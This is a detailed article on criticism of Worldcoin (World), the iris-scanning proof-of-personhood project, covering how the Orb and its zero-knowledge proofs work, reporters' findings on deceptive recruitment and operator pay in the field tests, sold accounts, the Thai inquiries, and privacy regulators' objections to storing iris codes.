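# Criticism of Worldcoin's proof of personhood by investigative journalists and privacy advocates

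## How Worldcoin works and the case its builders make

Worldcoin, a project renamed World in October 2024, scans people's irises to certify that each account belongs to one living person. It has paid many of these people in its own cryptocurrency, WLD. Tools for Humanity, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI founded with Alex Blania and Max Novendstern, builds the scanning device and the app. A nonprofit, the World Foundation, formally oversees the protocol, the technical rules on which the system runs. Investigative journalists have criticised how the project recruited people, and privacy advocates, including Edward Snowden, have criticised its design.

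### One person, many accounts

Most online services cannot tell whether a thousand accounts belong to a thousand people or to one. Computer scientists call exploiting this weakness a Sybil attack, which *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev et al., 2020) describes as the creation of many illegitimate personas on one network. It harms any system that distributes something per person, such as votes or shares of a currency, because someone with a thousand accounts collects a thousand times. The proposed remedy is proof of personhood, which gives evidence that an account belongs to a real person who holds only one such account, without revealing who that person is.

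AI has made fake people easier to create. In *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis*, Jain, Vance-Law and colleagues (2023) describe a 2020 experiment in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent over 30,000 emails, all supposedly from constituents, to more than 7,000 American state legislators. A language model of the time wrote half of the emails and students wrote the other half. The model's emails drew only 2 percent fewer replies.

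Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*, a hostile essay from the week of the 2023 launch, lists four things a website's operator might want to know about a user: whether the user is human, whether they are a unique human, whether they meet some condition such as being over 18, and whether they are a particular named person. Worldcoin set out to answer the first two. A CAPTCHA, the familiar "I am not a robot" puzzle, addresses only the first. It is possible to check that somebody has not signed up before without knowing their name, and most of the builders' privacy case depends on that.

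### From the app to the payment

A new user first installs World App on a phone. According to Biometric Update's *World ID changing the world or sci fi dystopia*, the phone then creates two cryptographic keys, a private one that the user must keep secret and a public one that the system can record.

The next step is a scan by the Orb, a metal sphere about the size of a football. BuzzFeed News reported that the consent form from the field tests (the sign-up campaigns before the 2023 launch) listed the Orb's sensors as a thermal scanner for body temperature, a 3D camera that maps the face, and high-resolution cameras for the body, face, eyes and irises. The Orb uses the iris images for the uniqueness check and everything else for the liveness check, which is meant to stop somebody from holding up a photograph. One man the reporters interviewed stared into the Orb for about 30 seconds.

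The Orb reduces the iris images to a string of digits called the iris code. *The Orb's Eye*, by Annett, Keagle and Giordano, gives its length as 12,800 digits, but wrongly treats the code and the World ID as the same thing. The code is used to check whether a person has enrolled before, while the World ID is the credential that the person uses afterwards.

To check whether the user is new, the system compares the code with every earlier one. WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, a copy of a chapter of the project's white paper, describes an arrangement in which Tools for Humanity ran this comparison on a server, and the work grew with every person who joined. The project has since split the codes among several parties so that no party holds a whole code. If no earlier code matches, the system adds the user's public key to a list of verified keys, and the user has a World ID.

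From then on, the basic protocol doesn't use the iris. Suppose an online poll allows one vote per person. The phone holds a secret number, *s*, and sends the poll a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically proves a statement without revealing anything else. Here, the poll can verify that the phone holds the secret behind one of the keys on the list, but the proof doesn't reveal which key.

That alone would not stop anyone from voting twice. So the phone also computes a number

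*N* = *H*(*s*, *a*)

where *a* identifies the poll and *H* is a one-way function, easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The proof covers this step too, so the user cannot swap in a different secret. A second vote from the same World ID yields the same *N*, and the poll rejects it. Another application has a different *a*, so its *N* looks unrelated, and two operators who compare their records find nothing in common.

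WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol* promises that, "so long as the private key does not leak", an observer of the proof cannot learn the public key or the iris code, and cannot tell that proofs in two applications came from one person. The condition matters because anyone who obtains *s* can use the formula to recompute *N* for each application and identify what its owner did there in the past. The proof also cannot hide what a user reveals by other means. For example, a shop that accepts a World ID together with a name and a delivery address knows who its customer is.

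The same mathematics can prove other facts about a person. McConvey (2026) reported in *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* that World published software in September 2026 for making such proofs on phones. Its intended uses include age checks.

Worldcoin also offers newcomers its own currency, WLD. During the field tests they got a voucher for $20 worth of WLD, and from late 2021 a promise of 25 WLD, but they could spend neither because the currency did not yet exist. From the launch in July 2023, users could receive the 25 WLD and claim another 1 WLD each week. Citation Needed valued the first payment at about $59 at that week's price. Users in the United States could not receive WLD.

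### The builders' argument

Worldcoin's builders want to give every person on Earth an equal share of a currency, so they have to stop people from collecting twice. At $59 a sign-up, somebody with a thousand fake accounts would collect $59,000. The scheme therefore needs a uniqueness check that works for billions of people, including those with no passport and no friends already in the system. The case for irises is that they differ from person to person, nearly everyone has them, and they are hard to fake. The zero-knowledge proof then keeps the check separate from whatever the person does next.

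Blania told BuzzFeed News that the company had not wanted to build hardware, let alone a biometric device: "It's just the only solution we found." He denied that the purpose was to harvest eyeballs in return for a worthless token. The builders argue that a proof of personhood is of little use to websites if few people hold it, so the token gives people a reason to join before websites adopt it. Blania also expected the token to fund the enterprise, because a currency becomes more useful and rises in price as more people hold it.

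In *Humanness in the Age of AI*, a 2023 post, the company extended the case to AI. It said societies need to limit the number of accounts per person, so that online votes and welfare payments stay fair, and to stop AI-generated content from deceiving people at scale. A uniqueness check meets the first need much better than the second, because a verified human can still paste in a chatbot's text. The check can only limit how many accounts one person uses to do so.

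Citation Needed objects that the rationale keeps changing, from redistributing wealth to recruiting cryptocurrency users to fending off AI. Schwartz, in *Sam Altman's A.I.-busting crypto token Worldcoin is live*, also saw the company shift its emphasis after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The criticism has some merit, but the identity product was already part of the plan. Months before ChatGPT, BuzzFeed News had seen a confidential company presentation that called the technology "a new kind of CAPTCHA for Web3" (Web3 is a loose name for services built on blockchains). The ambition to distribute money equally looks less credible, because the company and its backers reserved a quarter of all WLD for insiders, up from an original fifth.

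### Other ways to prove personhood

"The only solution we found" is a claim about the alternatives, and several existed. Siddarth and colleagues reviewed them in 2020.

In a web of trust, members vouch for people they know. Someone who invents a thousand personas will struggle to get real members to vouch for them, so the fakes have few connections to the rest of the network. But trust fades quickly beyond direct acquaintances, attackers can befriend real people, and a newcomer in a remote place may know no members. HumanityDAO, whose members voted on applicants after reviewing their social media profiles, reached around 640 members in 2019 and shut down in January 2020 after repeated attacks.

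In-person events can stop people from registering twice, because nobody can be in two places at once. At a "pseudonym party", everyone gathers at a set time, scans one another's codes and leaves with an anonymous token. This requires no biometrics or names, but everybody has to attend repeatedly because the tokens expire and new people must be able to join. Idena, a network that moved the idea online, had its members solve picture puzzles simultaneously about every two weeks. It paid them roughly $50 to $60 a month but still had only 4,012 validated identities in 2020. Its puzzles also had to be hard for machines. People solved 95% of them and AI teams solved 60 to 76%, but newer models have probably closed that gap.

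Government documents already exist in huge numbers, and officials check them. But showing a passport reveals the holder's identity, which proof of personhood is supposed to conceal. Siddarth and colleagues also cite an estimate that official identification is a problem for 1.1 billion people. A state that runs the system can also abuse it. Jain and colleagues note that even in Estonia, whose digital identity scheme stores data on linked encrypted servers, no technical barrier stops the government from using the system as it likes.

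The comparison with Idena favours Worldcoin's builders on scale. Worldcoin had 230,000 sign-ups by December 2021, more than fifty times Idena's figure, and the payments cannot be the whole reason, since Idena paid too. But the comparison does not show that scanning irises is the only way to prove personhood. Jain and colleagues favour combining many partial attestations, so that no single one is indispensable, and the failure of each method alone is no argument against combining them. They add that biometric checks exclude some people and that nobody can replace a compromised iris. Bryan Ford, who wrote a pioneering paper on proof of personhood in 2008, told BuzzFeed News that a solution that protected privacy would be a significant advance, but that he did not think Worldcoin had one.

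A valid proof shows that a verified person once enrolled the key, but it is weak evidence of who holds the phone today. According to Citation Needed, by 2023 people in Cambodia, Nigeria and elsewhere were taking money to sign up and hand over their accounts, many of them to buyers in China. "Every identity system has frauds," Blania told Schwartz. World has since added a check that compares an image from the phone's camera with the record from the Orb. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) describes its use in Zoom calls. The check should make a bought account harder to use, at least where a service asks for it.

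### From 2021 to 2026

The company announced Worldcoin in 2021, with a plan to give digital money to everyone alive. At a retreat that December for its best Orb operators, the contractors who sign people up, Blania said that 30 Orbs were in use in 17 countries. BuzzFeed News and *MIT Technology Review* published their investigations of the field tests in April 2022. The currency launched on 24 July 2023, when the project had about 2 million sign-ups and about 150 working Orbs. The project was renamed in October 2024.

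In 2026 World turned to established companies. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported new or expanded arrangements in April with Zoom, Tinder, DocuSign, the login company Okta and the investment firm VanEck. Users could now verify themselves with a selfie, a government document or an Orb, and each business would choose which it required. The builders presumably offer the first two, which need no iris scan, because they think a dating profile needs less certainty than a currency. In October, Bain Capital joined VanEck in adopting World ID, with Orbs in the offices to enrol employees.

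The project has fallen far short of its early target of a billion users by 2023. InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026), a Ukrainian report, compared that target with the nearly 18 million people whom Orbs had verified by April 2026, which is less than 2% of a billion. Axios reported 17.9 million sign-ups for World ID, probably the same company figure described more loosely. The project gained about 16 million people between its launch and that April, and at that pace it would reach a billion in the 2190s.

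TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026) reported that Tools for Humanity began laying off staff in June. The following month, the World Foundation raised $52.5 million by selling WLD to investors. PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026) relayed the foundation's latest count of more than 18 million people verified and more than 475 million World ID proofs used. That is about 26 proofs per person over the life of the project. Claiming the weekly WLD can require a proof, so a person who claimed every week could produce that many in half a year.

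### Two different complaints

Critics of the project make two complaints that call for different answers. The first is about what operators told people when enrolling them, what those people understood, and what they received. Tools for Humanity could in principle fix all of that with clearer forms and better-supported operators, without changing the Orb. Better cryptography would not help somebody who agreed to a scan without understanding it. The second complaint is about whether anyone should build such a system. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* quotes Snowden's advice, "Don't use biometrics for anything", and no reform of recruitment would satisfy him.

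## What reporters found in the field tests

Two teams of reporters investigated the field tests separately. Richard Nieva and Aman Sethi's article for BuzzFeed News, published on 5 April 2022, drew on interviews with eight current and former Orb operators, as well as contracts, internal presentations and more than 100 screenshots of chats between operators and executives. *Deception, exploited workers, and cash handouts*, by Guo and Renaldi (2022), appeared in *MIT Technology Review* the next day. Their team interviewed more than 35 people in Indonesia, Kenya, Sudan, Ghana, Chile and Norway, mostly people who had been scanned or had tried to be, along with some operators. They also watched a sign-up event in Indonesia, interviewed Alex Blania and sent the company seven pages of findings and questions.

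By March 2022 Worldcoin had scanned about 450,000 people in 24 countries, 14 of them developing countries by the World Bank's standards. Guo and Renaldi began investigating because three of the five countries the company presented as successful case studies (Indonesia, Sudan and Kenya) were poor. They concluded that the company's representatives had used "deceptive marketing practices" (quoted in Context's *What is Worldcoin and what does it mean for our privacy?*), had collected more personal data than the company admitted, and had not obtained valid informed consent.

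### Sign-ups in West Java and Sudan

Early one morning in December 2021, Iyus Ruswandi, a 35-year-old furniture maker in the Indonesian village of Gunungguruh, heard from his mother that a technology company was giving out social assistance at the local Islamic primary school. Some people had been queuing there since six. Village officials handed out numbered tickets, and Worldcoin's representatives collected email addresses and phone numbers and scanned faces and irises. Ruswandi asked one of them what charity this was but learned nothing new. He had lost most of his work in the pandemic and traded cryptocurrency in his spare time, so he was better placed than his neighbours to judge the offer. After searching online, he decided it was a scam to collect data. He wondered why a company seeking users for a new currency had started with poor villages, where its staff first had to set up email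 accounts for people, instead of with cryptocurrency enthusiasts.

Worldcoin held scanning events in about 20 villages in West Java. Ece Mulyana, the head of an Islamic primary school, heard the night before that his school would host one. He felt unable to refuse because the instruction came from a more senior official, Ade Irma. Mulyana said that Irma paid 2,000 rupiah, about 14 US cents, for each successful scan. He estimated that 170 people took part, which makes 340,000 rupiah, or just under $24. Irma's superior called the money a payment for "coffee and cigarettes", a local euphemism for a tip to officials.

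The sums were small, but Guo and Renaldi noted that Indonesian anti-corruption law forbids nearly all such tips and can punish both giver and receiver. The tips also affected what villagers believed. Many thought the event was a government programme, Mulyana said, and nobody told them that some of the officials promoting it were taking money to do so.

The money came from PT Sandina Abadi Nusantara, a firm founded by Muhammad Reza Ichsan and his mother. Worldcoin had named Ichsan a top operator. He said the firm did not pay villages but gave an operating fund to people who helped gather the public. Worldcoin said it had not known about the payments, called them isolated and opened an investigation. It suggested that most or all of them might be ordinary costs, such as permits or the use of a school. That fits poorly with the account of Irma's superior, who said none of the money was spent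 on renting the venue. When Indonesia suspended the project in May 2025, World was operating under PT Sandina Abadi Nusantara's registration, while the company running the service had none, according to Biometric Update's *Indonesia suspends World, Kenya says delete biometric data* and The Jakarta Post's *Govt suspends Sam Altman's biometric identity project over legal concerns* (2025).

At an Islamic high school in West Java, Worldcoin's staff asked to run a workshop on cryptocurrency. The school's activities coordinator recommended approval on the condition that the staff shared knowledge and did not push students to invest. The reporters watched the 45-minute session, in which staff helped more than a dozen students download the app, open email accounts and get scanned. Staff said little about cryptocurrency, Worldcoin or how to give or withdraw consent. At least one student was 15, too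 young under Worldcoin's terms. The students received their tokens in weekly instalments.

In Sudan, where operations began in March 2021, operators struggled to explain a digital currency to people who had no email address. They ran a contest with AirPods as the prize and got about 20,000 sign-ups. The company described both the contest and the misleading approach to the school as the isolated work of local operators. But it paid operators for each sign-up, which made a contest like this fairly predictable.

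### What people knew about the scan

None of the users Guo and Renaldi interviewed had heard from an operator that they were "test users", and none of the operators interviewed had told anyone this. Nobody had explained that the company would keep photographs and videos of users' faces and 3D images of their bodies to train its software, that it would treat their data differently from that of later users, or that they could ask the company to delete it. Worldcoin replied that it had fully informed everyone in the field tests and obtained their consent before they signed up.

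The company had been more open with its operators. The contract that BuzzFeed News obtained said, "You should think of yourself as a product tester," and stated that the Orb was for gathering data.

The terms, the privacy policy and the consent form were all in English. Ángel Rodriguez, a security guard on the Santiago metro, ticked the box in the app without being able to read them. By the company's account, the app did not link to the consent form until late 2021, at least a year after testing began. The form included a warning that the company's data policies might fall short of European law, and a statement that the Orb used radar to detect heartbeat and breathing. Worldcoin told the reporters that it had never built the radar feature and would remove the sentence, but it was still there when they published.

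The company told BuzzFeed News that it would soon translate the form into six languages to address the language problem, which the advocacy group Access Now had raised. It said operators were already addressing the problem: "their whole purpose and role is to explain to people what they consent to". Bryan Mtembei's experience makes this hard to accept, because nobody had explained to him what people were consenting to. He was a recent engineering graduate in Nakuru, Kenya, who began recruiting for Worldcoin after his own scan. He had hoped for some basic training but was told only to bring in more people so that he would earn more. About 40% of the people he approached worried about handing over biometric data. When he raised the same worry, a representative told him that the white paper answered it, but no white paper existed yet. The company said it had deliberately not published one because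 few people read long technical papers, and that its blog posts served the purpose.

Worldcoin and its users disagreed about what else the company collected. Several students in Nairobi said that operators had photographed their identity cards. Willis Okach, who later worked as an operator, recalled that this was to confirm he was not a robot, which was the Orb's own purpose. The company said it asked only operators for identity documents. It also said that phone numbers and email addresses were optional, though users had to provide them to use extra features such as sending and receiving Worldcoin. Mtembei said that his Orb would not register anyone without them.

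### Targets, pay and repeat scans

Operators started with one Orb and a target of around 500 sign-ups a week. Those who fell below 500 for two weeks in a row had to return the Orb, and those who passed 700 for two weeks in a row could get another. One operator said a company representative had advised them to "just tell people it's free money", but Worldcoin's written marketing guidelines prohibited operators from calling the currency a "great investment".

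The hardware often made the targets difficult to meet. One operator in Africa quit their job after being accepted, then waited five months for an Orb that overheated in the sun. When the operator sent it for repair, the company gave it to somebody else because the operator had missed their targets. Another operator reported that 60% of attempted sign-ups failed. Worldcoin called that Orb an "isolated outlier" and used the same words for complaints about late bonuses. It said more generally that "missteps are to be expected" before a launch.

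Three operators told BuzzFeed News that police in Zimbabwe, where banks are not allowed to process cryptocurrency transactions, had detained at least two people working with Orbs. Blania confirmed that there had been detentions and put the number at "less than five". The company then wrote a standard letter for operators to show the authorities, which described Worldcoin as a "social project". Operators also took the blame for the delayed currency. One team received hundreds of angry messages, and some of its members disconnected their SIM cards to escape them.

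The company normally paid operators $3 per sign-up in tether, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, and $6 for each sign-up above target. Little of this reached the recruiters. Mtembei earned 50 Kenyan shillings per scan, about 44 cents, and Okach earned 100 shillings. If Mtembei's operator was getting the usual $3, he passed on about 15% of it.

In March 2022 Worldcoin changed the scheme in certain markets. New users there could claim 2.5 WLD a week for ten weeks. If a user claimed at least three times, the operator earned $5.30, and otherwise $0.60. Let *p* be the share of users who came back often enough. The operator matched the old flat rate when

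5.30*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*) = 3

which gives *p* = 2.40/4.70, or about 51%. If only 30% of users returned, 500 sign-ups brought in $1,005 instead of $1,500. Successful operators may have had further to climb. Somebody who signed up 700 people against a target of 500 used to earn $2,700 with the bonus, and if the new scheme abolished the bonus too, they needed 69% of users to return.

The operators said their earnings fell, and some announced a strike from 1 April. Part of the fall may have been a delay, because no user could make a third weekly claim until at least two weeks after the first. The company said it was experimenting with incentives and told Guo and Renaldi that it was moving away from paying by the number of sign-ups. The change gave operators a reason to find people who wanted to use the product, but it also made their wages depend on whether users kept collecting a token that nobody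 could yet spend.

Paying operators per sign-up also rewarded cheating. Two operators told BuzzFeed News that people could be registered more than once, and one of them had repeatedly scanned about 20 friends in a single night to raise the count. Blania said repeat sign-ups had "definitely" occurred and that some early prototypes had not worked properly. Guo and Renaldi found a different fraud in Indonesia, where a businessman gained access to the wallets of more than 200 verified users in mid-2021 and withdrew the bitcoin that some early users had received instead of WLD. The company said he had exploited an early web version of the wallet, and that it had seen nothing similar since replacing that version.

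### How common the abuses were

Thirty-five interviews are not enough to establish what share of 450,000 people were misled. Reporters find people through contacts and complaints, and people with a grievance are more willing to talk. The articles also do not establish how many minors the operators scanned or how many officials took money.

Even so, "isolated" is a poor description of some of what the reporters found. The targets, the pay scheme and the English-only forms were company policy, so they affected far more people than the reporters met. It is also hard to attribute the interviewees' ignorance about test users to bad luck in choosing them. If half of all users had known, there would be only about a one-in-a-thousand chance that a random group of ten included nobody who knew. The interviewees were not a random group, but they came from six countries and included people whose job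 was to inform the others. The company was much better placed to measure the problem, but the replies that the two outlets printed contain hardly any figures apart from Blania's count of detentions.

More broadly, Blania argued that the reporters had examined "the testing operation of a Series A company", meaning an early-stage start-up, and that a few people were trying to make something work. Pixel Envy's *Worldcoin’s First Half-Million Test Users Are Treated More Like Unconsenting Subjects* answered that a company aiming for a billion users within about a year could not use its small size as an excuse. Inexperience is a fair explanation for an Orb overheating in Kenya, but a weaker one for not telling people they were part of a test, since telling them would have taken almost no effort.

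### The charge of crypto-colonialism

Pete Howson, who studies cryptocurrency and international development at Northumbria University, told Guo and Renaldi that Worldcoin was practising "crypto-colonialism". He meant that companies impose blockchain experiments on vulnerable communities because those communities cannot fight back. Howson (2021) had used the idea in an essay about plans for blockchain-based citizen identification in Ethiopia, before Worldcoin was announced. He considers crypto-colonialism worse than other digital colonialism because a decentralised system leaves few people to hold responsible when something goes wrong. Cryptocurrency enthusiasts tell newcomers to do their own research, but that advice is little use to people who know the internet only through the Facebook app that came with their phone.

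Worldcoin replied that it had tested on five continents, in a sample of countries meant to represent the world. This is a reasonable defense of its choice of countries. Fourteen of the 24 (58%) were developing countries, and well over half of the world's people live in such countries. A currency for everyone would eventually have to reach them.

Howson's argument, however, is mainly about bargaining power, so a representative list of countries does not rebut it. Guo and Renaldi observed that a promise worth less than half a dollar could persuade someone in Kenya to give up biometric data but would achieve little in Norway. They added that such data is cheaper and easier to collect where people have little money and weak legal protection.

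### Later reporting on duplicate scans and sold accounts

In August 2023 Nieva reported on Worldcoin again for Forbes, drawing on a confidential strategy memo and leaked recordings of a company retreat. Three people involved with the company told him that the early Orb had particular trouble scanning Asian people's eyes. In August 2021 it failed several times to scan one of the company's executives, an Asian American woman. A former employee blamed a lack of variety in the training data. The company answered that the Orb had by then scanned more than two million people on five continents, including Asia.

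He also reported a more damaging flaw. In late 2022 the company discovered that operators were tricking the Orb into registering one person several times, in part by having somebody else step in front of it just as a scan was ending. One source said the practice had been common in Kenya for a time, and another said a colleague had registered himself about 100 times. The company dismissed at least three Kenyan operators, who had used the trick to earn larger bonuses, and fixed the flaw with a software update in early 2023. A former employee said some colleagues saw an existential crisis, since the Orb's purpose is to prevent duplicate registrations. The company did not answer specific questions about the flaw but said it was investigating allegations of fraud. Blania's explanation from 2022, that early prototypes had been faulty, does not account for a trick that still worked at the end of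 that year. Nobody has published how many false registrations it produced, so the roughly 2 million sign-ups at launch are an upper limit on the number of people who had registered.

People traded verified accounts without exploiting any flaw in the Orb. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* reported prices under $30 in May 2023. The company denied that there was a black market in iris scans but said it had detected several hundred cases in which people's World IDs had gone to someone else's app. Buyers get control of an account rather than an image of anyone's iris, but that difference did little to help services that relied on the credential.

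The trade continued after the launch. For *Queues spotted in S'pore as people get their eyes scanned for cryptocurrency*, The Straits Times visited a Singapore mall on six days in May and June 2024 and found that migrant workers made up most of the queue for the Orb. An agent helped each of them create an account, and one worker said that they were paid about $45 in cash on average for handing over control of their accounts.

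### The Thailand inquiries

World began scanning people in Thailand in early 2025. That October, Whale Hunting's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin Partnered with $1.5 Billion Criminal Network in Thailand* reported that Tools for Humanity had "unwittingly" become entangled with a network tied to scam centres in Cambodia. The reports centre on Benjamin Mauerberger, also known as Ben Smith. Biometric Update's *Thailand suspected money laundering scheme investigation pulls in World* describes him as a South African money launderer wanted in several jurisdictions.

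In November the Thai authorities ordered World's local representative, TIDC Worldverse, to stop scanning and delete the biometric data of 1.2 million people. MLex's *Thailand probes Worldcoin iris-scan scheme over mass biometric data collection* (2026) reported that investigators searched five sites in Bangkok in January 2026 and seized four scanning devices. They wanted to find out whether anyone had stored the data.

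In June 2026 Business Insider revealed that Tools for Humanity had hired two law firms the year before. Biometric Update's *Tools for Humanity hired two law firms to probe bribery* relays the details. Sidley Austin examined whether the Thai business could have broken the American law against bribing foreign officials. Tools for Humanity said that it knew of no facts establishing a violation and had not known who Mauerberger really was. It said it had hired the lawyers, cut ties and tightened its checks on partners after learning of the allegations.

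The other firm, O'Melveny & Myers, looked into an employee's concern that senior leaders had approved six- and seven-figure payments to a foreign company to push up the price of WLD. Tools for Humanity responded only with a general assurance that it does business ethically and obeys the law. The reports suggest that the company was still expanding through local partners it had not vetted well, more than three years after it had called the payments in West Java isolated. None of them establishes that anyone at Tools for Humanity bribed an official, and hiring lawyers is not evidence of guilt.

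### What became of the images

In 2022 Worldcoin said that it would delete all biometric data from the field tests once it had finished training its algorithms, but gave no date. By the time of the Forbes report, the Orb deleted new users' iris images after computing the code unless they chose to have the images stored. In notices to users, Tools for Humanity now says that it may keep a video of a person's Orb verification for research if the person has explicitly agreed.

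It is still unclear what happened to the images of the first 450,000 people. The Conversation noted in August 2023 that the company had not said whether it had deleted the data from the test phase, and no later public statement or audit has clearly established that it did. The company may have kept its earlier promise to delete the data without announcing it. If so, it has passed up an easy way to answer one of the most serious complaints against it.

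Even after deletion, the software would still work better for having trained on those faces and eyes. The iris codes are also separate from the images, and Snowden objected in 2021 that a company could delete every scan and still keep the codes.

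## The objection to storing iris codes and to central control

On 23 October 2021 Edward Snowden, who had exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013, responded to a post by Altman about Worldcoin. The company was promising to delete its iris images, but Snowden pointed out in a tweet reproduced by ForkLog that it would still keep the iris codes, which he called hashes, and that those would match future scans. "Don't catalogue eyeballs," he wrote. *Edward Snowden Calls Out Cryptocurrency Startup for Scanning Users’ Eyeballs* (holo.mg, 2021) gives his reason for opposing any use of biometrics: "The human body is not a ticket-punch."

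AMBCrypto's *‘Don’t catalogue eyeballs’ is Snowden’s response to Worldcoin* quotes Altman's public reply that all anyone "could ever tell is if someone has already signed up", and that the hash was "cryptographically decoupled" from the user's wallet and later transactions. Snowden called the privacy techniques "clever and appreciated" but thought the biometric data could still be misused. He agreed with Altman that existing payment companies were terrible for privacy, but he wanted to remove middlemen and advised against becoming another one.

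Altman also admitted he had underestimated people's "visceral reaction" to biometrics, which he said the field tests had not revealed. CoinDesk's *Why Everyone Is Mad at Sam Altman's Worldcoin* (2021), a hostile column, argued that he was either out of touch or pretending to be surprised. The worries Bryan Mtembei encountered while recruiting in Kenya suggest that anyone could have learned of this reaction by asking the recruiters.

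Snowden and Altman hardly disagreed about the facts. Snowden was objecting to Altman's one exception, that someone could tell whether a person had signed up.

### Why the code has to recognise an eye

Two scans of the same iris are never quite identical, because the light, the angle and the eyelashes change. An ordinary hash function, like those that protect passwords, gives a completely different output if a single bit of the input changes. It would turn two scans of one eye into unrelated strings, so the same person could sign up twice. Citation Needed noted that Worldcoin had renamed its "IrisHash" the "IrisCode" and removed most references to hashes from its website. The new name is more accurate, and it strengthens Snowden's point, because the stored code has to stay similar across scans of the same eye.

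Here is a toy version with codes of 10 bits.

| Scan | Code | Bits that differ from the stored code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored code | 1011001110 | | |
| Same eye, a year later | 1011011110 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A stranger's eye | 0010100111 | 5 | 0.5 |

Unrelated codes differ in about half of their bits, as two series of coin tosses would. If the system treats any share of differing bits below 0.3 as a match, it recognises the first person and admits the stranger.

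The real system works the same way on a larger scale. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) describes how each 12,800-bit code comes with a mask marking the bits that an eyelash or eyelid has obscured. The system declares a match if the fraction of differing bits, among those usable in both scans, falls below a fixed threshold. It tries 31 slightly rotated versions of each new code, in case the person tilted their head, and it checks both eyes. That makes 62 comparisons for every person already enrolled, or about 1.1 billion for each newcomer once 18 million people have joined.

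If one comparison in a trillion produced a false match, the system would wrongly turn away up to one honest newcomer in 900. A stricter threshold for declaring a match would turn away fewer honest people but let more duplicates through.

### What a holder of the codes could do

From the launch in July 2023 until May 2024, the project stored the codes as plain text in a database on Amazon's cloud. The fullest public analysis of the risks comes from Bavaria's data protection authority for the private sector, which had jurisdiction because the project's European companies were based there. Its decision of December 2024 appeared in English as BayLDA (2025).

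Altman conceded the simplest misuse, in which someone with the database and a fresh scan of a person's eye finds out whether that person enrolled. They can also compare the codes with those in another iris system, such as a border control database, and link the records. BayLDA worried that a thief could enter a stolen code into a foreign search system for wanted people, in a country where the victim could not challenge it. It also thought that an attacker could sometimes reconstruct fragments of an iris from its code, and that these might reveal diseases such as melanoma of the eye.

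The Worldcoin Foundation answered that an iris code without a name identifies nobody. It said that ordinary photographs lack the resolution and infrared light that the Orb uses, and that outsiders don't have its algorithm. BayLDA replied that a good enough photograph from social media might work, that the algorithm was a lightly adjusted version of a standard one, and that an approximate copy of a code would be enough for a match. The foundation is more convincing about ordinary photographs than about its broader claim that the codes identify nobody. A government could photograph irises with an infrared camera at an airport, and the codes are designed for approximate matching.

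Altman's claim about decoupling is also only partly true. The zero-knowledge proofs hide a person's later activity, even from somebody who knows which code belongs to which key. But the iris code and the public key arrive at the project's servers together when a person enrols, and whether anyone keeps a record connecting them depends on the operator, not on cryptography. BayLDA also noted that using a World ID always sends the user's IP address to the project.

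These risks last a lifetime. People can change a leaked password, but, as BayLDA put it, nobody can "grow" a new eye. Since people can enrol at 18, the authority judged the security of the codes over about 80 years, to roughly 2100. It had to assume that in that time laws would change and some governments might gain access to the database.

### Splitting the codes

The company has made two main changes in response to such worries. One is an offer to store the images, encrypted, on the user's own phone. This protects people against a leak of images from the company's servers, but it does not address Snowden's objection, which already assumed that the images had been deleted.

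In May 2024 the foundation also replaced the plain-text database of iris codes with secure multiparty computation. In this method, several parties compute on data split among them so that none sees the whole.

Suppose the stored code is 101 and there are two parties. For each bit, the system picks a random digit for party A and gives party B whatever digit makes the total end in the right bit:

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 |
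|---|---|---|---|
| Stored code | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Party A's share | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Party B's share | 4 | 8 | 6 |

In the first column, 7 + 4 = 11, and the last digit, 1, is the bit. Party A can't work out the bit from its 7 alone, because B's share could just as easily have been 3, which would make the bit 0.

The parties can still compare a new code, say 110, with the stored one. The number of differing bits equals the number of ones in the two codes combined, minus twice the number of places where both have a one. The new code has ones in the first two places, so each party adds its shares for those places. Party A gets 9 and Party B gets 12, which makes 21. That ends in 1, so there is one place where both codes have a one. The totals of all their shares, 14 and 18, make 32, which ends in 2, so the stored code contains two ones. The number of differing bits is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2,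 and 101 and 110 do differ in two places. The actual system uses remainders modulo 65,536 instead of last digits, so that the counts don't overflow.

In the 2024 version, the two parties were Tools for Humanity's German subsidiary and Worldcoin Europe, a subsidiary of the foundation. Both received each new code in plain text before splitting it, and both kept their shares on Amazon's cloud. BayLDA considered this little different from one organisation keeping two databases and assigning an employee to each.

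Bloemen and colleagues designed a better successor, in which the Orb itself splits the new code and sends the shares to three parties, so that none of them sees the whole code. The system can also combine the results so that the parties reveal only whether there is a match, not which stored code matched. Two of the researchers worked for the foundation, and in their paper they accept much of the critics' case. They call a single database of codes a "prime target" for thieves and acknowledge that its owner could misuse it to discriminate against an ethnic group.

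The three-party version encodes each secret in a straight line. For the secret 1, the line could be 1 + 4*x*, with each result replaced by its remainder after division by 11. At *x* = 1, 2 and 3, this gives the shares 5, 9 and 2. One share fits every possible secret equally well, but any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret. The scheme thus protects the codes from one curious party, but two parties that pool their databases can restore every code in them.

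That makes the choice of parties crucial. World has since named outside operators, including the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg and the blockchain company Nethermind. A university with a reputation to lose is a much better guardian than a sister company. However, the design makes it hard to keep the parties physically separate. Bloemen and colleagues estimated that the machines would exchange 130 gigabytes a second when checking ten sign-ups a second against ten million people, and they expected the parties to sit in the same data centre. Independent institutions could still depend on a single data centre operator.

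The published protocol assumes that the parties running it follow the rules, even if they are curious about the data, and that a majority are honest. In *BioBind*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2026) found nothing in the published design that would let an outsider check whether the operators had added a newcomer's code to the database. If the operators left it out, that person could enrol again. Wang and colleagues did not audit the running system, and Bloemen and colleagues say that their protocol can be adapted to resist parties that cheat.

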